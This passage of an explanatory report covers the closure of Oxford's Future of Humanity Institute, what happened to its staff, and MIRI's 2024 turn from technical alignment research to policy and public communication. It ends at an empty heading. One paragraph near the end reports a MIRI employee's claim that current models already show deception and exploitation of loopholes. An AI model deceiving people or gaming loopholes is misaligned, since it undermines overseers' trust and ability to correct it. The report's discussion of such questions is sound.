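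FHI's work was also unfamiliar to the philosophy department. FHI wanted to hire people quickly, hold conferences and work with businesses and nonprofits. As far as Sandberg knows, its project with the reinsurer Amlin was the department's first collaboration with industry. An office that mostly served philosophers would have had few established procedures for such requests, so they may have taken longer than routine ones.

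Sandberg settles on this kind of explanation in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal essay from the week of the closure. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, with many small holes where unusual fish can hide. FHI, he writes, was a fish that "grew too big for its hole", and had to either enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours or remain exposed to predators. In his account, the closure was partly a result of FHI's success. The institute was also partly responsible, because he thinks an organisation must adjust its relationships with those around it as it grows.

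The timing fits the explanation that FHI was a poor fit for the Faculty of Philosophy. The institute expanded rapidly after the 2018 grant and reached its greatest size in 2019, and the freeze came the following year. But a poor fit does not explain why Oxford closed the institute when it was small again, or why nobody moved it somewhere more suitable. If the faculty did block the transfer to Physics, as FHI's staff suspected, it refused an obvious way to get rid of the burden, which makes hostility or a wish for control a more likely motive.

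Some people have wondered whether Oxford simply preferred a different kind of AI research. Birkbeck's *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers* records that in September 2020 the University announced the institute's initial team of three philosophy professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two graduate students. The institute has since moved into Oxford's new humanities centre and is still based in philosophy. Oxford clearly did not object to philosophers studying AI. The only sign that the new institute displaced FHI is that it launched in the same year as the freeze, and FHI's salaries came largely from donors who wanted to support FHI.

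### The email, FTX and effective altruism

News coverage of the closure gave a lot of space to scandal. *Cherwell*'s headline used Émile P. Torres's description of FHI's work, and the article discussed Bostrom's email and Sam Bankman-Fried. Ough notes that *The Guardian* put Elon Musk in its headline because of a single donation. Such coverage is evidence that FHI had become an embarrassing subject for Oxford by 2024, but it does not show that embarrassment caused the closure.

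Neither scandal can explain the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed. Bostrom's email became public two months after the collapse. The commenter who had been consulted for the earlier review of FHI's position in Oxford thought only that the email can't have helped the institute find allies.

The email could have influenced the decision to let the contracts lapse, which came in late 2023, only a few months after the University finished investigating Bostrom. Officials might have denied this even if it were true, since it would have been awkward to close an institute over a matter on which they had just cleared its director. But there is no document or witness to show that the email influenced them.

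The affair also made a rescue of FHI less likely, even if officials ignored the email when they decided the institute's future. While Bostrom was suspended, he could not negotiate with the University or look for a new home for the institute.

FHI's link to effective altruism is the only part of its reputation that could have mattered before 2020. The former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had rarely shown much interest or pride in the movement, although much of it began there. This may have left FHI with fewer supporters. But the link can hardly have been decisive, because the Global Priorities Institute had equally close ties to effective altruism and stayed open in the same Faculty after FHI closed. Ough describes that institute as less zany and "more academically legible", which again suggests that FHI's methods and conduct mattered more than its association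 with the movement.

### What would settle the question

The freeze most likely resulted from both FHI's rapid growth and its neglect of the Faculty. The growth explains why the problem became acute around 2020, and the neglect helps explain why the Faculty responded so severely to FHI when it could work with a similar institute. Some people in the Faculty may also have been hostile, but former staff infer this mainly from the effects of the restrictions. By late 2023 FHI had lost most of its researchers and administrators because of the freeze, so officials could have concluded that little was left to preserve. The scandals may have made the decision to close it easier.

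The best new evidence would be the Faculty's minutes and correspondence from 2019 and 2020. If officials were mainly worried about workload, these records should contain estimates of the staff time FHI required, and perhaps offers to lift the freeze if the institute paid for more administrators. If they were worried about conduct, the records would contain warnings and lists of breaches. Evidence of hostility might include objections to FHI's research, or new conditions imposed after FHI had met the old ones.

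Details of the talks with Physics could also show whether the Faculty of Philosophy wanted FHI to move elsewhere or obstructed the move. The findings of the review that preceded the email affair would help too. The date of Open Philanthropy's approach would show whether it could have contributed to the freeze. Records of how long the Faculty took to process grants and appointments for the Global Priorities Institute would provide the comparison that the 308 emails lack.

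Oxford is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a request might uncover some of these papers, although the law protects personal information and allows other exemptions. Timpson or the Faculty's administrators could also explain what they had asked FHI to change before the freeze, and whether it had refused.

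## What happened to the Oxford staff and their work?

Few people lost their jobs when FHI closed, because most of its staff had already left. Several senior researchers stayed until the end, some of them after nearly twenty years at the institute. Most of the junior researchers left during the freeze, when their contracts ran out. The worst harm to the operations staff, who handled the administration, came while FHI was still open.

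### The senior researchers

Bostrom left university employment. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his Oxford professorship from 2008 to 2024 and gives his present position as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit. Its entry in the official register of companies, Companies House's *Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited*, lists only one director, Tobias Newberry, who took up the role on 7 August 2023 and gives his occupation as chief of staff. Newberry had previously spent a few years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, according to a commenter on Sandberg's report.

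The company was set up some months before the Faculty decided to let FHI's last contracts lapse, in the same month that the University cleared Bostrom over the 1996 email. Someone close to him was probably preparing for the end of FHI by then, although he says his own position at the company began only in 2024.

When Ough interviewed him that year, Bostrom called himself "a free man" and said he had had enough of academia, but he has kept writing. His book *Deep Utopia*, about how people might live if the development of superintelligence went well, came out three weeks before FHI closed. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how soon to build superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and argues that even a high probability of catastrophe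 is often worth accepting. FHI's case against risking extinction had relied heavily on the value of future generations, which he deliberately leaves out of this paper.

Toby Ord still works at Oxford, as a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to its staff page, *Dr Toby Ord*. He also sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which FHI's governance team became. Ough's 2025 chapter places Ord and the former research scholar Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no affiliation with the University. Ord is a research affiliate there, according to Forethought's page *Toby Ord*, which also describes him as a senior researcher at Oxford University.

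One part of Oxford let Ord's contract lapse, and another now employs him to work on one of FHI's main subjects. He is not the only link between FHI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Michael Osborne, who co-directs the initiative, helped produce a widely cited estimate in the early 2010s that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, as part of an Oxford Martin programme that Bostrom directed. Ben Garfinkel, who was on FHI's governance team when it started in 2017, is also on the initiative's staff list. In its statement about the closure, Oxford predicted that researchers elsewhere in the University would continue work in the field, and they have done so in AI governance.

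Anders Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. According to *Neurotech*, an episode of the podcast unNatural Selection, the centre is part of the city's Institute for Futures Studies, and his research there focuses on risks that are unlikely but would do great harm. He had studied such risks at FHI. He has also discussed how energy and waste heat might limit the growth of AI on a Future of Life Institute podcast. He has been slow to finish *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. In both 2024 and 2025, Ough described it as coming soon.

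In 2025 Ough reported that Eric Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy, but did not name an employer. Stuart Armstrong, who joined FHI in 2011 to work on AI safety, is co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up trying to build fundamentally safe AI. Ough does not list him among the researchers who stayed until the end, so he may well have left for reasons unrelated to the closure.

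### The junior researchers and doctoral students

Sandberg writes that the junior researchers who left during the freeze have "gone on to great things", but he does not list them or their jobs. Most of them would have left eventually anyway, since FHI extended only a minority of first contracts. The freeze may therefore have done less harm to them than to the people FHI would have hired next, who will not appear in any account of its alumni.

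Ough writes that dozens of former staff now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. Some had gained relevant experience at FHI, which lent several junior researchers to government departments as advisers on technology policy. The governance team left together, so its members kept their jobs and colleagues.

Moorhouse is one of the few research scholars whose path is easy to trace. He worked alongside Ord for two years, studied space governance and institutions that might protect future generations, and was at Forethought by 2025. He told Ough that FHI had been "a crazy and interesting thing to be part of". Jan Kulveit worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and left before it closed.

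Jan Leike, who left FHI well before 2020, has had the most prominent career. He went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. He became head of alignment at the AI company OpenAI, and by November 2024 he had moved to its competitor Anthropic, according to Ough. His career suggests what a spell at FHI could lead to in its best years, but because he left so early, it is poor evidence about the people who left under the freeze.

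Lewis Hammond worked at the institute throughout its decline and learned of the closure from an IT worker. Even so, he told Ough that he mainly felt grateful, and that it had been "both exciting and humbling" to work among the people there. Ough does not mention Hammond's next job in either of his accounts.

From 2018 FHI also paid scholarships to Oxford doctoral students whose research was close to its own, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. These students were taking their degrees in other parts of the University, so the closure should not have stopped them from finishing. They would have lost regular contact with FHI's researchers, and perhaps their desks. Neither Sandberg nor Ough explains what happened to any scholarships that had not yet ended.

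### The operations staff

FHI's researchers had few ordinary duties partly because the operations staff took on so many. In a tribute in Sandberg's report, Bostrom praises the staff's "heroic efforts" and doubts that even FHI's researchers fully appreciated them. He mentions Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked through his in-tray at weekends, and Tanya Singh, who worked 21- and 22-hour days.

Bostrom also mentions Carrick Flynn, who arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Bostrom told Ough a similar story about an unnamed Yale law graduate, presumably Flynn, who started as an unpaid intern and later became a junior administrator. The job paid "next to nothing", he said, because of the University's salary rules.

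Flynn has mixed feelings about such praise. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that FHI had once been almost alone in its field and might have closed before its ideas spread. He credits the operations staff with keeping it open long enough and is deeply grateful to them. But because of the "terrible consequences" for their health, families and careers, he wanted to discourage anyone else from making the same trade. He called Singh a hero but wondered whether her self-sacrifice had been foolish, and said that Snyder-Beattie's famous productivity had required enormous deprivation.

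Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run FHI's administration in the early 2010s, agreed with Flynn and put more of the blame on the institute. He wrote that FHI had a well-meant habit of praising people for working "stupidly hard/long" when it should have been fixing an obviously dysfunctional situation. This bothered him while he was there and was part of why he left. He is certain the situation could have been fixed in his time. He also says the Faculty was not the only source of the administrative load.

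Ó hÉigeartaigh left years before the freeze began, so his account suggests that the freeze was not the only cause of the overwork. The freeze must have made things worse by preventing FHI from replacing people who left, but the institute already relied on a few people's willingness to work extreme hours. Bostrom's tribute, though sincere, is an example of the habit that Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised.

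Flynn does not name anyone who became ill or say how many people suffered lasting harm, perhaps to protect their privacy. Singh described FHI's decline to Ough as "death by a thousand paper cuts", but Ough does not report what she did after leaving in 2022. Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the institute from the inside at different stages, so we know enough to say that the harm was real, but it is unclear how common it was.

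### Did the staff do well?

Most of the FHI researchers anyone has traced seem to have done well after the closure and stayed in the same field, but few have been traced. Ough's two accounts together give a later position for only about half a dozen people besides Bostrom. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, and many more people passed through it in nineteen years. The usual account is that FHI's people in general did well. Ough writes that they have largely ended up in the same field, and FHI promised in the closing statement on its website that alumni would continue its research at Oxford and elsewhere.

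Nobody seems to have published a full list of what former staff did next. Successful people are much easier to find, because they have staff pages, appear on podcasts and give interviews. Someone who spent a year looking for work, left research for an unrelated job, or had to stop working because of their health would leave far less of a public record.

The researchers who did well also had advantages that had little to do with how FHI closed. The institute chose unusually able people, some of whom could have earned far more elsewhere. While it shrank, AI companies, governments and nonprofits took up the subjects it had studied, so its former staff had a growing number of possible employers. Most academics who lose a fixed-term post are less fortunate. When the closure became public, Richard Chappell said he hoped FHI's staff had other work to go to, which he called "far from a given in academia".

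It is therefore fair to say that the best-known researchers did well, and probably that the governance team did too. For the rest of the junior researchers, this is plausible but unproven. It can't fairly be said of the operations staff, since the most direct testimony about them describes lasting harm.

### The work that was lost

About two weeks after the closure, *Nature* published a news story, Adam (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute shuts*, on what was next for "deep future" research. Some of FHI's work continued elsewhere. AI governance had moved out in 2021, and Sandberg took his research on the far future to Stockholm. Other work never happened, and the best-documented example is from 2020, four years before FHI closed.

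Oxford could not readily accept a funder's money for the planned expansion of Kulveit's COVID-19 forecasting project. "We had the best forecasters and some idea about what was coming," Kulveit told Ough.

The plan did not fail for lack of money or expertise. The hiring freeze was probably not the cause either, since Kulveit made his plans during the first wave, before the freeze, which Ough dates to late 2020. An independent charity might have accepted the same grant and hired the software engineers Kulveit needed within weeks.

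According to Ough, FHI's staff believed that bureaucratic delays of this kind led to deaths. That is much harder to establish, because the new forecasts would have had to be accurate and better than what governments already had, and officials would have had to act on them. Ough does not give the size of the grant, the University's reasons in its own words, or the accuracy of the first forecasts. FHI also contributed to research on the pandemic in other ways. Its list of key papers includes a 2021 study by Jan Brauner and colleagues on how well government measures had worked against COVID-19.

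Some of FHI's research may also have been lost because nobody published it. When staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, one person suggested that too much research was ending up in private Google documents, where it had little wider influence. Ten colleagues voted for this suggestion, compared with 15 for the most popular one. Such documents are easily forgotten once their authors no longer work together, and nobody seems to have reported how many later became papers.

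FHI's former staff also miss the institute as a place to think. Sandberg often failed to reach his own office because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. He believes FHI could have achieved far more if it had continued. Ough thinks none of the surviving organisations is half as rich in philosophical ideas. In his eulogy, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation FHI had been, and that maybe this was all right.

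Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who criticised Bostrom's leadership, would consider the loss much smaller. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was poor, and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She thinks it is a mistake to divide existential risk into categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and would instead look at the institutions and incentives that raise the overall risk. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that this approach was valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institute.

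In a personal essay quoted in the discussion of his report, Sandberg wrote that FHI may have developed a shared picture of the future that needed more constant challenge. He hoped for more organisations like it that did not all think alike. The scattering of FHI's staff might help with this if former colleagues are now more willing to criticise one another's work.

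## Why did MIRI stop putting technical research first?

MIRI's leaders, unlike FHI's, chose the change that transformed their institute. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, explained in January 2024 that policy and communication would probably matter more than research from then on. MIRI had changed its main aim several times before. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) gave roughly this history:

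| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem, then called the "Friendly AI" problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and clear reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the new field of alignment research to a good start |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new alignment programme that relied heavily on software engineering |
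| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI had also once moved in the opposite direction, from outreach to research. Until 2012 it ran training in rational thinking and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, alongside its research. The training became a separate organisation, and Singularity University bought the conference in December 2012. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, MIRI had provisionally decided to cut its outreach in the summer of 2012, while it was still negotiating the sale.

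MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for doing less outreach. It was unclear whether more outreach would achieve much, and FHI and a new centre at Cambridge were already reaching the public with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI thought its advantage was in mathematics. A mathematician could start work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's beliefs about AI, and the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft within hours of it going online. Small workshops cost about $5,000 each, so MIRI could cheaply test whether they produced results. In 2024, when FHI closed, MIRI was rebuilding its outreach.

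### The programme that failed

By early 2017 MIRI's senior staff expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, somewhat sooner than they had a year or two earlier. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), one reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go without any great conceptual breakthrough. They still thought it quite likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But if AGI came sooner, there would be less time for slow mathematical work, and AGI would be more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI began hiring software engineers and doing some exploratory research that it did not intend to publish, at least that year.

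MIRI expected to make less progress in its public work. Nate Soares, then the executive director, rated that progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Work on logical uncertainty and a related problem had scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, and he predicted a 2 for 2017. The lower forecast reflected both the hours MIRI planned to spend on these problems and how hard he expected further progress to be.

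Soares (2018) described the new programme in general terms in *2018 Update*. Most modern AI systems come from *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It can produce very capable systems whose workings nobody understands. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could build and inspect, and to test some deep alignment problems in software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

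The programme had the same purpose as agent foundations. Soares called this purpose "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had puzzled over how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Mathematicians had once been just as confused, but later ones worked out concepts that any student can now learn. Soares hoped MIRI could do the same for ideas such as "optimisation". He did not expect the software to compete with ordinary machine learning.

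MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that some discoveries about alignment could help people build dangerous AI sooner. He gave probability theory as an example of a discovery that cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself but helped researchers invent machine learning that can. He contrasted it with interval arithmetic, which makes errors easier to control by putting upper and lower limits on the result of a calculation, but does not make computers faster. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own results would resemble. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody would share their ideas.

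Soares expected this secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, outside researchers could not correct its mistakes, and donors would have less evidence that the work deserved their money. He judged that faster research would make up for these drawbacks.

At the end of 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Soares and some colleagues still had some hope for the theory, but they thought AGI might arrive fairly soon and the work was moving too slowly to be ready in time.

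Lack of money was not the cause. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and spent more than $7.4 million, over four times as much as in 2016. It spent some of the increase on moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

MIRI has never published enough about the programme for outsiders to choose between Soares's three explanations. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee said a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't fit the programme that began in 2017, so the employee may have misremembered them or meant a later project. The employee also thought the agent foundations work had been a clear success.

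The programme's failure is weak evidence about alignment research in general, because MIRI had tried to avoid gradient descent altogether, while most other researchers were working on systems that used it. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about those researchers' proposals, but the programme had not tested that judgement.

### From regrouping to campaigning

MIRI considered other research plans before it turned to politics. Its 2020 update mentioned three: to house a wider range of alignment projects, to commit to an entirely new approach, or to carry ideas from the failed programme into later work. Some of the programme's staff left, some tried to rescue parts of it, and others began different experiments.

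In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising ideas, supported its older research on a smaller scale and debated with other people in the field. It also helped set up a shared office for organisations such as Redwood Research, another alignment group. MIRI's leaders wrote at length about their views, which were bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he did not see a way out "through hard work alone". Soares later recalled that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths.

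The mood changed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. That February, Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast Bankless. In March he published an essay in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI models. By then Bourgon had started a trial as MIRI's head, and his appointment became official in June. Soares thought Bourgon was better placed than himself to use the new political opportunities. When MIRI (2023) announced its new leadership in October, it added that technical research was "no longer our top priority". The January update therefore explained a strategy that MIRI had been following for most of a year.

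### The argument of January 2024

Put as premises, Bourgon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may build AI that is smarter than humans within a few years.
2. If they build it before they know how to align it, it will very likely cause human extinction.
3. Alignment research is moving too slowly to be ready in time.
4. Governments could prevent the disaster by agreeing to halt progress towards such AI, and the events of 2023 made an agreement seem less unlikely than before.

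He concluded that MIRI should put most of its effort into making a halt more likely. The halt would have to last until people understood AI far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments were not ready for this, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI did not want a permanent ban, and thought it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

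The argument can hold even if a halt is unlikely. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment research has a 1% chance of being ready in time and a halt has a 3% chance of happening. A halt is then the better hope for the world, but whether MIRI should work on it depends on how much MIRI's effort would change each chance. A small group of mathematicians might do more to raise the 1% than the 3%. So the argument also assumes that MIRI could make more difference in politics than in research. Several of the objections concern this assumption.

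### The evidence

MIRI cited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, as evidence that AGI might be near. Some of its staff had not expected the models to be so good. These staff concluded that people might be able to build dangerous AI with few or no further advances in its design.

MIRI also polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, though it did not say how many took part. Their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away, and most answered less than ten. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. The poll shows that the leaders' sense of urgency was common within MIRI, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to want to work there.

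MIRI supported the claim about slow research mainly with its own assessment of the field, and did not try to measure progress in the update. It thought most alignment researchers were studying questions that missed the central difficulties, or were assuming them away. In MIRI's newsletter, which resumed that April, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, also pointed to a report by the MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, who argued that training powerful AI would lead to catastrophe by default unless there were fundamental advances first.

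The evidence about public opinion was more concrete. Yudkowsky's essay was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of scientists and other public figures, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a forum at the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

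These events show that powerful people had become willing to discuss extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that those people would support a halt. Many people may have read the essay because they found it outrageous. The statement did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and three of its signatories ran companies that were racing to build it. Asking for a probability does not commit a senator to voting for a treaty. Bourgon partly allowed for this, arguing that even if policymakers rejected a halt now, early work could make one easier to achieve if a serious accident later changed their minds.

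### The communications strategy

On 29 May 2024 MIRI (2024) published a separate *Communications Strategy*, written by Gretta Duleba, its communications manager. MIRI's aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI. Duleba had been an engineering manager at Google and then a relationship counsellor.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. It did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. But it wanted to keep talking to technical readers, partly because they were best able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

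Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, but MIRI chose to be blunt. Her main reason was that MIRI believed moderate language could not win support for such drastic measures. She also said that other organisations were already seeking compromises, that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, and that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short term.

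The plan distinguished "rock" content, which stays useful for years, from "wave" content, which responds to the news. Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, read its website or a book, and then follow it on social media. Duleba prioritised the lasting material: a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. The team would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because other groups were better at both. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. He was already short of time and energy, and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

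Duleba wrote that policymakers would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. This seems too simple. The company heads who signed the extinction statement evidently took the risk seriously but kept building AI. A government could also understand the danger and refuse to stop because it did not trust its rivals to stop. MIRI answers that the halt must be worldwide and enforceable, but in that case persuading policymakers is only part of the job.

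### Dissent from the research manager

MIRI printed an objection to the new priorities in a footnote to its announcement, naming the objector only as Lisa. This must be Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage its research and who is thanked in another footnote for her comments on the post.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but thought that in the longer term it could add more, compared with other groups, through research. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work and to direct its research towards regulation, for example by finding scientifically sound measurements on which to base safety standards. She thought regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risk, and that MIRI might be unusually able to provide them. She also expected more from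 influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers than from major new laws in the next one to three years.

Thiergart managed the research staff, so she had an obvious interest in keeping research central. But even someone who accepted that solving alignment would take far too long could agree with her that MIRI should contribute to policy as a research group rather than as a campaigner.

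MIRI adopted part of her proposal. By April 2024 it was starting a technical governance research team, with Thiergart and Barnett as its first members, and planned to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. In its May strategy, MIRI ranked this work alongside policy and communication, above technical alignment research.

### Could a research group do politics?

When Bourgon's announcement appeared on the EA Forum, one commenter praised it but pointed out that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving alignment, and that campaigning might need quite different people. Another asked how confident MIRI could be that an organisation built for foundational research would make a difference in policy.

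MIRI's earlier statements support them. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research and "not in outreach work", and MIRI had argued much the same in 2013. Public interest in AI had grown by 2023, but this did not make MIRI any better at outreach. In the online discussion of the October announcement, a MIRI staff member admitted that direct talks with policymakers were "pretty far outside of our area of expertise".

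Yudkowsky had already made one clear mistake in the wording of his *TIME* essay, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that they should do so to enforce an international agreement, but the phrase was easy to quote on its own and ridicule. Duleba, who had helped to edit the draft before she joined MIRI, later said that they had not foreseen the reaction and that she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake.

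US law also limits how much charities like MIRI may spend on influencing legislation, including on staff time. MIRI therefore gave technical advice to groups with more freedom to lobby, such as the Center for AI Policy. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about political skill, since MIRI could leave the negotiation of laws to others. MIRI still needed to be good at explaining AI risk to ordinary people. Yudkowsky had been writing about the subject for two decades, though mostly for technically minded readers.

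### Was alignment research too slow?

LessWrong users disagreed most strongly about whether alignment research was as hopeless as MIRI believed. One commenter thought that researchers might solve the problem, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look stuck to most people even when it is close to a breakthrough. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it.

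This is a good reason not to treat the problem as insoluble, and it resembles what Soares wrote in 2018, when he expected insights to come from small groups and then spread quickly. But it does not make a breakthrough before AGI likely. The history of science also includes many problems that stayed unsolved for centuries, and MIRI was worried about a deadline of perhaps ten years.

Wei Dai, an independent thinker who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could quickly solve alignment itself and was now probably overconfident that nobody could. He warned that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose its credibility, even if the progress was an illusion. It would then struggle to make any other argument about AI risk, and other people who had called for a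 pause might lose credibility too.

Dai nevertheless supported something like a pause. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded at another 50%, which together imply about a 75% chance. He counted as a disaster any outcome in which humanity loses most of its potential. On his view, the case for stopping does not depend on MIRI's extreme pessimism about alignment. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that he himself would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time. He argued that it was more honest to use the argument that had actually persuaded MIRI and accept the damage if it proved wrong.

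Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the official argument. They believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to first make some people much smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. Critics replied that this would take decades or generations. If so, the halt would have to last at least as long, which is much harder to achieve than a pause of a few years.

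Other readers worried about the effect on recruitment. One wrote that by "giving up", MIRI had demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. This would make the pessimism partly self-fulfilling, because slower progress would seem to confirm it. Another replied that if the problem can't be solved in time, it is right to say so. This reader had also found MIRI's change of heart demoralising but meant to keep working on preventing catastrophe. Neither gave figures, and it is hard to say how many people MIRI discouraged. Its warnings had also drawn many of them to the subject.

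The dispute continued after the change of strategy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai returned to MIRI's plan of about 2013, which he understood as building a Friendly AI that would reshape the world. He considered the defence that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be, and wrote that MIRI had abandoned the plan mainly because of new evidence of alignment's technical difficulty. So Dai, one of MIRI's most persistent critics, accepted that the evidence since 2013 had made alignment look harder, although in 2024 he had thought MIRI too certain.

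Others thought MIRI had not learned enough from the evidence. A critic in the discussion of the 2025 fundraising appeal quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky first made his case when AI researchers wrote their programs by hand, and that he reached the same conclusions about systems trained on data. She thought training on data might make alignment easier, since the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

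A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. The employee added that modern methods made the problem worse, because developers grow their systems without understanding them, and that current models already showed the deception and exploitation of loopholes that MIRI had predicted. This behaviour suggests that alignment remains unsolved, but it doesn't show how long a solution will take. Another participant objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "almost certain to kill everyone". The case for putting policy first requires only a moderate version of MIRI's pessimism, namely that alignment research will probably not be ready before AGI.

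### How abrupt was the change?

MIRI's spending and research plans changed gradually. According to its account at the end of 2024, MIRI began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public communication more than two years later. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. By the time Bourgon announced the new strategy, MIRI had gone three years without a research programme that its leaders had much confidence in.

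MIRI's attitude to the public changed much more sharply. For a long time, many of its staff avoided talking about how powerful AI could become, in case this encouraged people to build it faster. In 2018 MIRI was keeping its discoveries secret, and Soares wrote that it was not trying to persuade anyone or to build up the field. Just over four years later, Yudkowsky asked *TIME* readers to support a worldwide ban. In the discussion of the October 2023 announcement, a staff member wrote "I think it's time to freak them out" about the general public.

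The agent foundations researchers had less warning than one might infer from these dates. Their work predated the programme that failed, and in 2020 MIRI described some of it as its most interesting public research that year. The team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI did not try to expand it. In its January 2024 announcement, MIRI promised to continue alignment research, but it closed the team before the end of the year.

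## What happened to MIRI's researchers?

In January 2024 MIRI wrote that it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team. In April it was still supporting "various technical research programs". On 14 June MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month.

In its January announcement, MIRI promised this team less than it seemed to. It wanted a larger research staff to explain its results better and explore new ideas. Soares and Yudkowsky had so little hope in technical alignment by then that a careful reader might have guessed the team was at risk, though probably not that it had less than six months left.

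### What the team worked on

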